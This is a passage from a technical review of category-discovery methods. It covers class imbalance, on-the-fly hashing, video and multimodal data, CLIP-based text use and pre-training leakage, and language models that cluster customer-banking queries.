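Wang, Hu and Han also derive a lower bound on how many unlabeled images any method needs. The bound grows in proportion to the number of classes and the number of domains. The derivation assumes that every new class has at least a minimum number of examples, which a rare class may not have.

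Balanced pseudo-labels can also split large classes and merge small ones. Suppose the bank's log has 70 queries about failed top-ups, 15 about vanished money and 5 about found cards, and the system has three clusters. UNO's balancing step assigns 30 queries to each cluster. Failed top-ups can fill two clusters, and the remaining ten then share the third with both smaller intents, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

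Other arrangements are possible, but equal clusters limit them all. If class c makes up a share s_c of the data and there are as many clusters as classes, K, then

ACC ≤ Σ_c min(s_c, 1/K).

The limit here is 56%. UNO balances each batch separately, which makes the problem worse for very rare classes. An intent that accounts for one query in a thousand is missing from 77% of random batches of 256, but UNO still has to assign its cluster an equal share of every batch.

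SimGCD's entropy term allows the correct grouping, but that grouping has an entropy of only 0.65, compared with 1.10 for an even split. The term therefore favors the even split by 0.44(1 − λ)ε, which the other losses have to outweigh.

BaCon, a 2023 method for classes of unequal size, estimates the class sizes instead of assuming they are equal. One part of the network learns embeddings with a contrastive loss, and the method bases its estimate on these embeddings. The other part uses the estimate to adjust its pseudo-labels. This should stop the system from splitting failed top-ups to fill a quota. But if the embeddings don't separate found cards from lost ones, the size estimate will be wrong too. A wrong estimate also hurt MMO's results on Herbarium 19.

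FREE's last step, which Feng and Ge designed for difficult classes, may also help rare ones. It first picks a class and then draws examples from it, so a small class can appear in training more often than its size would suggest. This step raised accuracy on paintings from 42.8% to 45.6%. But it relies on predicted classes, so it can't pick a rare class that the system has merged into a larger one.

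Failures on a rare intent lower the average of the per-intent accuracies much more than they lower ACC. A system that gets every query right except the five about found cards has an ACC of 94% but an average accuracy of 67% over the three intents.

### One input at a time

In on-the-fly discovery, the system trains on labeled data and then has to assign each new input to a class as soon as it arrives. He et al. treat this as a separate setting. K-means and balanced pseudo-labels need a whole set or batch of examples, so they don't fit the task.

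One simple approach starts a new cluster whenever an input is too far from every existing center. The clusters then depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. Suppose the distance limit is 3 and the first member of each cluster remains its center. Inputs at 0, 2 and 4, in that order, form two clusters, because 4 is too far from 0. If the input at 2 arrives first, all three join the same cluster.

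Hash codes avoid this dependence. The system keeps only the sign of each number in a short embedding, writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and treats every distinct code as a class. An input gets the same code whenever it arrives, and nobody has to choose the number of classes in advance.

The weakness is that the code can flip after a tiny change near zero, yet may stay the same after a large change elsewhere. The table uses invented embeddings.

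| Image | Embedding | Code | Cosine similarity to image A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, −0.50, 0.02 | 101 | 1 |
| B | 0.70, −0.60, −0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.10, −0.10, 0.90 | 101 | 0.17 |

A and B are almost identical but land in different classes, while A and C share a class despite having little in common.

Longer codes make classes less likely to share a code but make each image more likely to get a wrong one. Suppose 200 classes receive their codes at random and each bit of an image's code has a 5% chance of being wrong. With 8 bits, 46% of classes have a unique code, and 66% of images get the correct code for their class. With 12 bits, the figures are 95% and 54%. With 32 bits, almost every class has a unique code, but only 19% of images get the correct one, and the rest are scattered over many tiny classes. Training can make the bits more reliable for known classes, but a new class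 may have values close to zero on several bits, which makes those bits unreliable.

*TALON* (2026) lets the system keep learning at test time. For a bank, this could improve the groups as more queries arrive, but early mistakes could also affect later predictions. The bank could reduce that risk by reclustering the stored queries every night and using each on-the-fly prediction only until the next clustering.

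### Video, point clouds and medical images

SimGCD's losses also work on video, though less well. In *Video Generalized Category Discovery*, Safaei and Patel (2026) used them with VideoMAE, a backbone pre-trained on video, and tested them on three human-action datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on known classes, then on new classes. VideoGCD is their method.

| | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Something-Something-V2 |
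|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 21.6 / 25.7 | 12.5 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 9.5 |
| SimGCD | 87.9 / 52.7 | 70.6 / 27.4 | 40.8 / 27.1 |
| VideoGCD | 92.6 / 65.8 | 71.2 / 33.4 | 43.3 / 31.8 |

SimGCD is twice as accurate as k-means on new UCF-101 actions, but it is strongly biased toward known classes, where its accuracy is 35 points higher. Something-Something-V2 is harder because its classes are fine-grained interactions with objects, so the order of events matters more.

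VideoGCD keeps SimGCD's losses but changes the network. SimGCD adjusts only the last block of the backbone, whereas VideoGCD trains small added matrices in every block. This change alone raised SimGCD's accuracy on new UCF-101 actions from 52.7% to 61.2%, which is most of VideoGCD's gain. Safaei and Patel think video needs more adjustment because video backbones learn from smaller and more specialized collections.

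VideoGCD also adds eight small subnetworks, four for known classes and four for new ones, and a loss that discourages switching between them from one frame to the next. Together with two losses that balance their use, these additions gained another 4.6 points. The reserved subnetworks are meant to protect new classes from the stronger training signal of known ones. The exact split doesn't seem to matter, since results on two datasets changed little when the ratio of known to new subnetworks varied from 1:3 to 3:1.

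VideoGCD's advantage over SPTNet, an image method, on new classes can disappear when the methods have to estimate the number of classes. On HMDB-51, VideoGCD's new-class accuracy fell from 33.4% to 27.2% under this condition, while SPTNet's rose from 31.8% to 33.0%. VideoGCD still had the higher overall accuracy.

*RaGCD* (Liu, 2026) combines photographs of objects with point clouds, which record their three-dimensional shape. Photographs are more useful for telling a closed laptop from a hardcover book, because the two have similar shapes, while point clouds help more when reflections obscure an object's surface. RaGCD gives more weight to whichever source yields the more confident prediction, and the weights shifted as intended when Liu corrupted one source. Relying on confidence is risky for new classes, though, because a classifier can confidently mistake a new class for a known one,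 such as a coyote for a dog. Liu describes the confidence estimates as heuristic and doesn't treat them as probabilities of being correct.

He and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Feng and colleagues that groups unseen kinds of skin lesions. Like UNO, it trains a model on one view of an image with pseudo-labels from another, and it takes the uncertainty of those labels into account. So swapped pseudo-labels can also be used for medical images, and contrastive losses and self-distillation can also be used for video. In each case, the researchers had to add something for the new kind of data.

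### Several changes at once

Feng and Ge motivate their work with hospitals, where images from different sources look different and new diseases can appear. A new disease may be rare, and most of its cases may come from a single hospital. An image's style would then help predict the disease, contrary to the assumption behind HiLo. SSB-C can't test this because its corrupted images are copies of the clean ones, so both domains have the same class mix. DomainNet's class mix may differ between domains, but neither HiLo's experiments nor FREE's vary it deliberately.

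One unfamiliar domain is also easier to handle than several. When Wang, Vaze and Han put all five unfamiliar domains in the unlabeled data, with fewer images from each, HiLo's accuracy fell from 7.4% to 3.1% on doodles and stayed about the same on the other four domains. They did not combine this test with unequal class sizes or with inputs that arrive one at a time.

All of these domain-shift experiments use images, so we can infer little from them about the bank's telephone transcripts. FREE's amplitude swap has no obvious equivalent for text. HiLo's separation of early and late layers could be tried with BERT, but the early layers of a language model contain much of the information about individual words. A query's intent often depends on those words, so removing that information from the final embedding could make the intents harder to separate.

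## Web-scale pre-trained models and what still counts as unseen

Intents that are new to a bank's chatbot, such as complaints about failed top-ups, probably appear many times in the web text used to train a language model. Likewise, the web images used to train a vision backbone probably include most of the bird species that a benchmark treats as new. A system built on such a model may score well because the model already learned the classes during pre-training.

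### Three meanings of "unseen"

A class can be unseen because it has no labels in the task, because the task's training data contain no examples of it, or because the pre-training data contain none either. Most benchmark scores cover only the first case, since the training data include unlabeled images of the new classes. On-the-fly discovery is stricter because the new classes first appear at test time. Neither setting controls which classes were in the backbone's pre-training data.

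This problem predates web-scale models. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) notes that many earlier methods started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the classes treated as unseen. The paper tested the effect by removing related classes from ImageNet before pre-training, such as folding chairs and rocking chairs when desk chairs were an unseen class. Accuracy changed only slightly. This suggests that the overlap had little effect, but the test used a single dataset of office objects. ImageNet also has no captions, whereas web collections often pair an image with the name of what it shows, which is close to a label.

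How much this matters depends on the user. A bank only needs a system that works without labels for its new intents, and it benefits if the backbone's pre-training data included text about top-ups. A botanist with an undescribed species needs a system that works on plants nobody has named, and a high score on well-known birds is weak evidence that a system can do this.

### How CLIP-based methods add text

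OpenAI trained CLIP on images and text from the web so that its image encoder and text encoder give an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of the class names. Discovery methods can't do this because the names of the new classes are supposed to be unknown, so they need another source of text.

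*CLIP-GCD* (2023) searches a collection of text for descriptions that match each unlabeled image. TextGCD starts from a long list of names, uses a language model to describe each one, and matches the descriptions to images with a large CLIP model. It then trains one classifier on images and one on text, and combines their votes. *GET* (2024) trains a small network to turn an image's embedding into artificial words that the text encoder can process, so it doesn't need a list of names.

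Caselli, Mistretta and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralGCD*, object that TextGCD and GET treat images and text as separate inputs and take long to train. Their method describes each image by its similarity to thousands of words. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(cⱼ) is the embedding of word cⱼ, entry j of the description is

zⱼ(x) = cos(f(x), g(cⱼ)) / τ.

An image of a sparrow gets high values for "bird" and "wings" and a low value for "car". The classifier then takes these values as input instead of the image embedding.

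Most of the roughly 22,000 words on the list are irrelevant to any one dataset. To find the useful ones, SpectralGCD applies a softmax to each image's values and computes how the words vary together over all the images. It keeps the strongest patterns, which account for 95% of the variance, and gives word j the importance

sⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢⱼ²,

where λᵢ is the strength of pattern i and vᵢⱼ is the part that word j plays in it. If the method kept every pattern, sⱼ would simply be the variance of word j. Suppose half the images show birds and half show cars. "Beak" has a value of 0.8 for birds and 0.1 for cars, "wheel" has the reverse, and "outdoors" has 0.1 for both. "Beak" and "wheel" are then equally important, while "outdoors" has an importance of 0 and drops out.

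SpectralGCD also trains its CLIP model to reproduce the word similarities of a larger one, and much of its accuracy comes from this guidance. On CUB, it scored 79.2% with the larger model's guidance, 72.7% when the guiding model was no larger than its own, and 71.6% without guidance. Using word similarities as the classifier's input contributes less. When Caselli and colleagues replaced them with image embeddings and kept everything else the same, accuracy on new birds fell from 78.5% to 73.7%, and accuracy on known birds rose slightly.

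The default word list may inflate accuracy. It comes from several benchmark datasets, so it probably contains the names of many "new" classes, and a list that already includes the right names makes discovery close to zero-shot classification. With a list from OpenImages, a large general collection, SpectralGCD's accuracy on new car models fell from 87.4% to 82.0%. TextGCD, run without its generated descriptions, fell from 83.8% to 75.6%.

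Han, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Like Humans*, avoid this by using only the names of known classes. Their method, AL-GCD, stores the embedding vᵢ of each labeled image with the embedding tᵢ of its class name. For an unlabeled image with embedding v, it builds a text embedding

t̃ = Σᵢ aᵢtᵢ,

where the weights aᵢ are a softmax over v·vᵢ/√d, and d is the number of dimensions. A photograph of a BMW coupe might get 60% of its text from "Audi S5 Coupe" and 40% from "BMW X5 SUV". Further layers refine the weights. To train them, the method treats some known classes as unknown and penalizes the distance between t̃ and the embedding of the true name. It then mixes t̃ with the image embedding and passes the result to an existing discovery method.

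Adding AL-GCD to three CLIP-based methods raised overall accuracy by an average of 5.0 points across six datasets, with the largest gains on fine-grained datasets. With SelEx, however, it lowered accuracy on the new classes of CIFAR-100 from 77.6% to 69.8%. The table gives percent accuracy on all unlabeled images. The last row, from He and colleagues, is for a method that uses no text.

| | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
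|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | 77.0 | 78.5 | 58.9 | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| TextGCD | 76.6 | 86.9 | 50.8 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| SpectralGCD | 79.2 | 89.1 | 63.0 | 86.1 | 93.4 |
| SelEx + AL-GCD, CLIP | 84.1 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 80.4 | 92.7 |
| HypCD, DINOv2 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 88.6 | 92.3 |

Text clearly helps only on cars. HypCD leads by 7 points on birds and 17 on aircraft, although its different backbone may explain much of this lead.

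### How familiar the "new" classes are to CLIP

A simple check is to give CLIP the class names and see how many images it labels correctly without further training. The first two rows below show Caselli and colleagues' results for the CLIP model that most discovery methods use. The other rows compare backbones under SimGCD, using figures that He and colleagues collected. All values are percentages.

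| | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with names, known classes | 56.1 | 67.6 | 20.8 | 67.3 | 84.9 |
| CLIP with names, new classes | 56.3 | 58.2 | 31.9 | 70.3 | 83.5 |
| SimGCD with CLIP, all classes | 71.7 | 70.0 | 54.3 | 81.1 | 90.8 |
| SimGCD with DINOv2, all classes | 71.5 | 71.5 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 89.9 |

On three of the five datasets, CLIP does about as well on the new classes as on the known ones, and on aircraft it does better on the new classes. The benchmark's split into known and new classes therefore has little effect on how well this backbone performs. The new classes have no labels in the task, but pre-training has already linked many of them to their names.

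This familiarity may help discovery. On birds and cars, where CLIP can name more than half the new-class images, it beats the original DINO by 11 and 16 points. On aircraft, where it can name fewer than a third, CLIP and DINO are level, and DINOv2 is almost 10 points ahead of both. CIFAR-100 doesn't fit the pattern, because CLIP names 70% of its new-class images but leads DINO by only one point.

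He et al. warn that CLIP's success on open-world tasks may come from memorization. A model can memorize particular test images or learn the classes from other images, and these are separate worries.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was 14 points more accurate on ImageNet test images that had near-duplicates in web training data than on those that had none. Part of that gap may be because widely copied pictures tend to be typical and easy to classify. According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), CLIP's developers found an overlap of about 5% between its training data and CIFAR-100 that improved accuracy, and no overlap that significantly affected accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft. If accuracy rose by 14 points on 5% of the images, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points, so copies alone can't explain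 much of these scores.

It is harder to dismiss the worry that CLIP may have learned the supposedly unseen classes during pre-training. It could have learned a car model from a thousand captioned photographs, even if none of them were test images. *GraphVL* (2024) responds to concerns about leakage by giving competing methods the same CLIP encoder. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the classes new to the encoder.

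Testing on classes that CLIP can't name is more informative. *GET* used NEV, a 12-class dataset on which CLIP scored 10% when given the class names, barely above the 8% expected by chance. The paper reports that its artificial words still helped in this test, which it calls a toy experiment. For Herbarium 19, Han and colleagues conclude that memorization gives negligible benefit, citing an accuracy of 0.037% for CLIP with the names. But random guessing among 683 species would score about 0.15%. A result that far below chance may reflect a problem with the names, and CLIP's training data may still have included pictures of the plants without their names.

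On Herbarium 19, SimGCD scored 47.9% with CLIP and 44.0% with DINO, a much smaller gap than on birds or cars. On new species alone, Han and colleagues report 39.9% and 36.4%. So CLIP has only a small advantage on the one large benchmark whose classes it apparently can't name. A high CLIP-based score on CUB is therefore better evidence that a method can sort familiar birds than that it can find unknown species.

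### Naming the groups

Pre-trained models can also suggest names for the groups, a task that He and colleagues call semantic category discovery. Plain discovery leaves the naming to a person. In one method, CLIP compares the images in each cluster with about 68,000 entries from WordNet, a database of English words. The method keeps the names that are most often among the best matches for individual images, then repeats the comparison using only those names. A later method, FineR, uses one model to describe visual details, a language model to propose names from those details, and a third model to match the names to images.

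Both methods rely on existing words, so an undescribed plant species would at best get the name of a related one. This is less of a problem for customer queries. "Found a card after reporting it lost" is an adequate name for an intent, and a language model can generate it even if that intent was never a category in its training data.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of language models on this task. It used 15 known intents from Banking and 5, 10 or 15 new ones. Each prompt gave ChatGPT all the test queries and the number of groups to form. One version contained nothing else, another added the names of the known intents, and a third added three labeled queries for each known intent. The table gives clustering accuracy in percent.

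| | 5 new intents | 10 new intents | 15 new intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on BERT, no training | 52.0 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| ChatGPT, no known intents | 88.0 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| ChatGPT, names of known intents | 92.0 | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| ChatGPT, labeled queries | 74.7 | 56.7 | 49.8 |
| DeepAligned | 100.0 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| DKT | 93.3 | 80.7 | 76.5 |

Labeled queries from known intents lowered ChatGPT's performance, although DKT and DeepAligned learned from the same kind of data. Labeled queries from the new intents helped, so ChatGPT could use examples of the classes it had to sort, but it failed to transfer what the known intents had in common with the new ones. Song and colleagues suggest that it treated the known examples as noise.

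The test sets had only five queries per new intent, so with five intents a single query was worth 4 points. The limit on prompt length kept the experiment small and made the comparison uneven, because DKT and DeepAligned could train on many more unlabeled queries than ChatGPT received.

Part of ChatGPT's deficit came from failing to put each query in exactly one group. With 15 new intents, it left out 24% of the queries on average and put 4% in more than one group. The scorer assigned the missing queries at random. If the same share was missing with the best prompt, ChatGPT was right on about 75% of the queries it placed, which is close to DKT's score. However, the missing queries may have been harder than average.

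ChatGPT also named its groups, but the names were broader in some runs than in others. It described queries about topping up by phone as concerning Google Pay or Apple Pay in one run, and as "Payment related inquiries" in another. When it had to choose the number of groups itself, it formed 5 groups for 5 intents, 14 for 10 and 23 for 15.

### Language models as clusterers in 2026

Input length is less of an obstacle than it was. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) gave ten language models whole sets of documents in single prompts, along with the true number of clusters. The nine clustering tasks covered scientific papers and online discussions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.6 on V-measure, which is closely related to NMI, and k-means on the best embedding model scored 66.7.

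The other language models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash 43.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 21.7, so a bank can't assume that any recent model will work well enough. Language models can also cost far more than embedding models. Running the full benchmark, which includes other tasks, cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 cents with an embedding model of similar overall quality. El Assadi and colleagues recommend embedding models for clustering.

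A language model can also write the categories first and sort the texts afterwards. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, divide this work among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions:

1. Several agents read random samples and draft named groups with short definitions.
2. Another agent merges the drafts into one list, checking some of the texts behind each group.
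3. An auditor tries to place texts that no agent has read yet, and marks those that fit nowhere.
4. Other agents look for overlaps and gaps, and recommend splitting, merging or renaming groups.
5. A cheaper model assigns every text to one group or to "none", using only the names and definitions.

This removes two of ChatGPT's weaknesses, because the texts don't have to fit in one prompt and the final model handles each text separately, so it can't lose track of a long list. The written definitions should also help. In the 2023 study, giving ChatGPT the true names of the new intents improved its classification only slightly, but adding descriptions improved it considerably.

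On seven benchmarks, including Banking and CLINC, the mean ARI was 47% higher in relative terms than that of the strongest earlier method tested. The user can also state the purpose in words, for example by asking for categories that a support team could act on. The supermarket in the earlier example could ask for pasta grouped by shape instead of conveying this through labels.

### Settling doubtful pairs for a smaller encoder

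Another option is to keep the small encoder and use a language model only to judge which texts are similar. ClusterLLM (2023) prompts a language model to pick which of two candidate texts is closer to a given text, then trains the encoder on these choices. Other methods turn the language model's answers into rules about which texts belong together.

Such answers can be wrong, and forcing a choice makes this worse. In *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash labels 32 pairs per request and may return "uncertain". The prompt describes how fine the groups should be but doesn't list the classes. The tests group the same CLINC queries by 150 intents and by 10 broad topics, so the right answer for a pair can change with the instructions.

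Wang and Zhou (2026), in *LEDGER*, keep a record of how strongly the language model supports each pair. For every text, the method retrieves the most similar ones and asks for a score from 0 to 1 on whether each belongs to the same category. If a pair receives n scores that add up to s, its training target is a Beta distribution with parameters

a = ε + s and b = ε + n − s,

where ε is a small constant. Suppose the model gives "I found my card" and "Can I use my old card again?" a score of 0.8. The target is then centered near 0.8. If the model later judges the pair from the other side and again answers 0.8, the center hardly moves, but the distribution becomes narrower because there is more evidence.

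Pairs with high enough scores become links in a graph. If A is linked to B and B to C, the method can group A with C without a direct judgment of that pair. A false link can also spread errors, such as grouping texts about found cards with texts about lost ones, so the method learns during training how far information should travel along the links. A final encoder is trained to reproduce the result and can process new texts without further requests.

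The number of requests grows with the number of texts instead of the number of pairs. A log of 10,000 queries contains almost 50 million pairs, but sending one block of candidates per query takes only 10,000 requests. Across seven datasets and four starting encoders, LEDGER had the highest average accuracy and NMI of the six methods compared.

None of these 2026 experiments repeats the test that ChatGPT failed most clearly, which was using labeled examples of known intents to group new ones. They also don't show whether language models still overestimate the number of groups, because El Assadi and colleagues supply the true number and Löwe and Silcock supply a range. A bank with thousands of labeled queries therefore can't tell from these results whether to train a method like DKT on those queries or describe its categories in a prompt.

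Memorization is a concern for text too. Banking has been public since 2020, so a recent language model may have been trained on its queries and their intents. Leaving the list of intents out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the training data. The bank could get a cleaner comparison by having staff label a few hundred recent queries from its private log and running both approaches on them.
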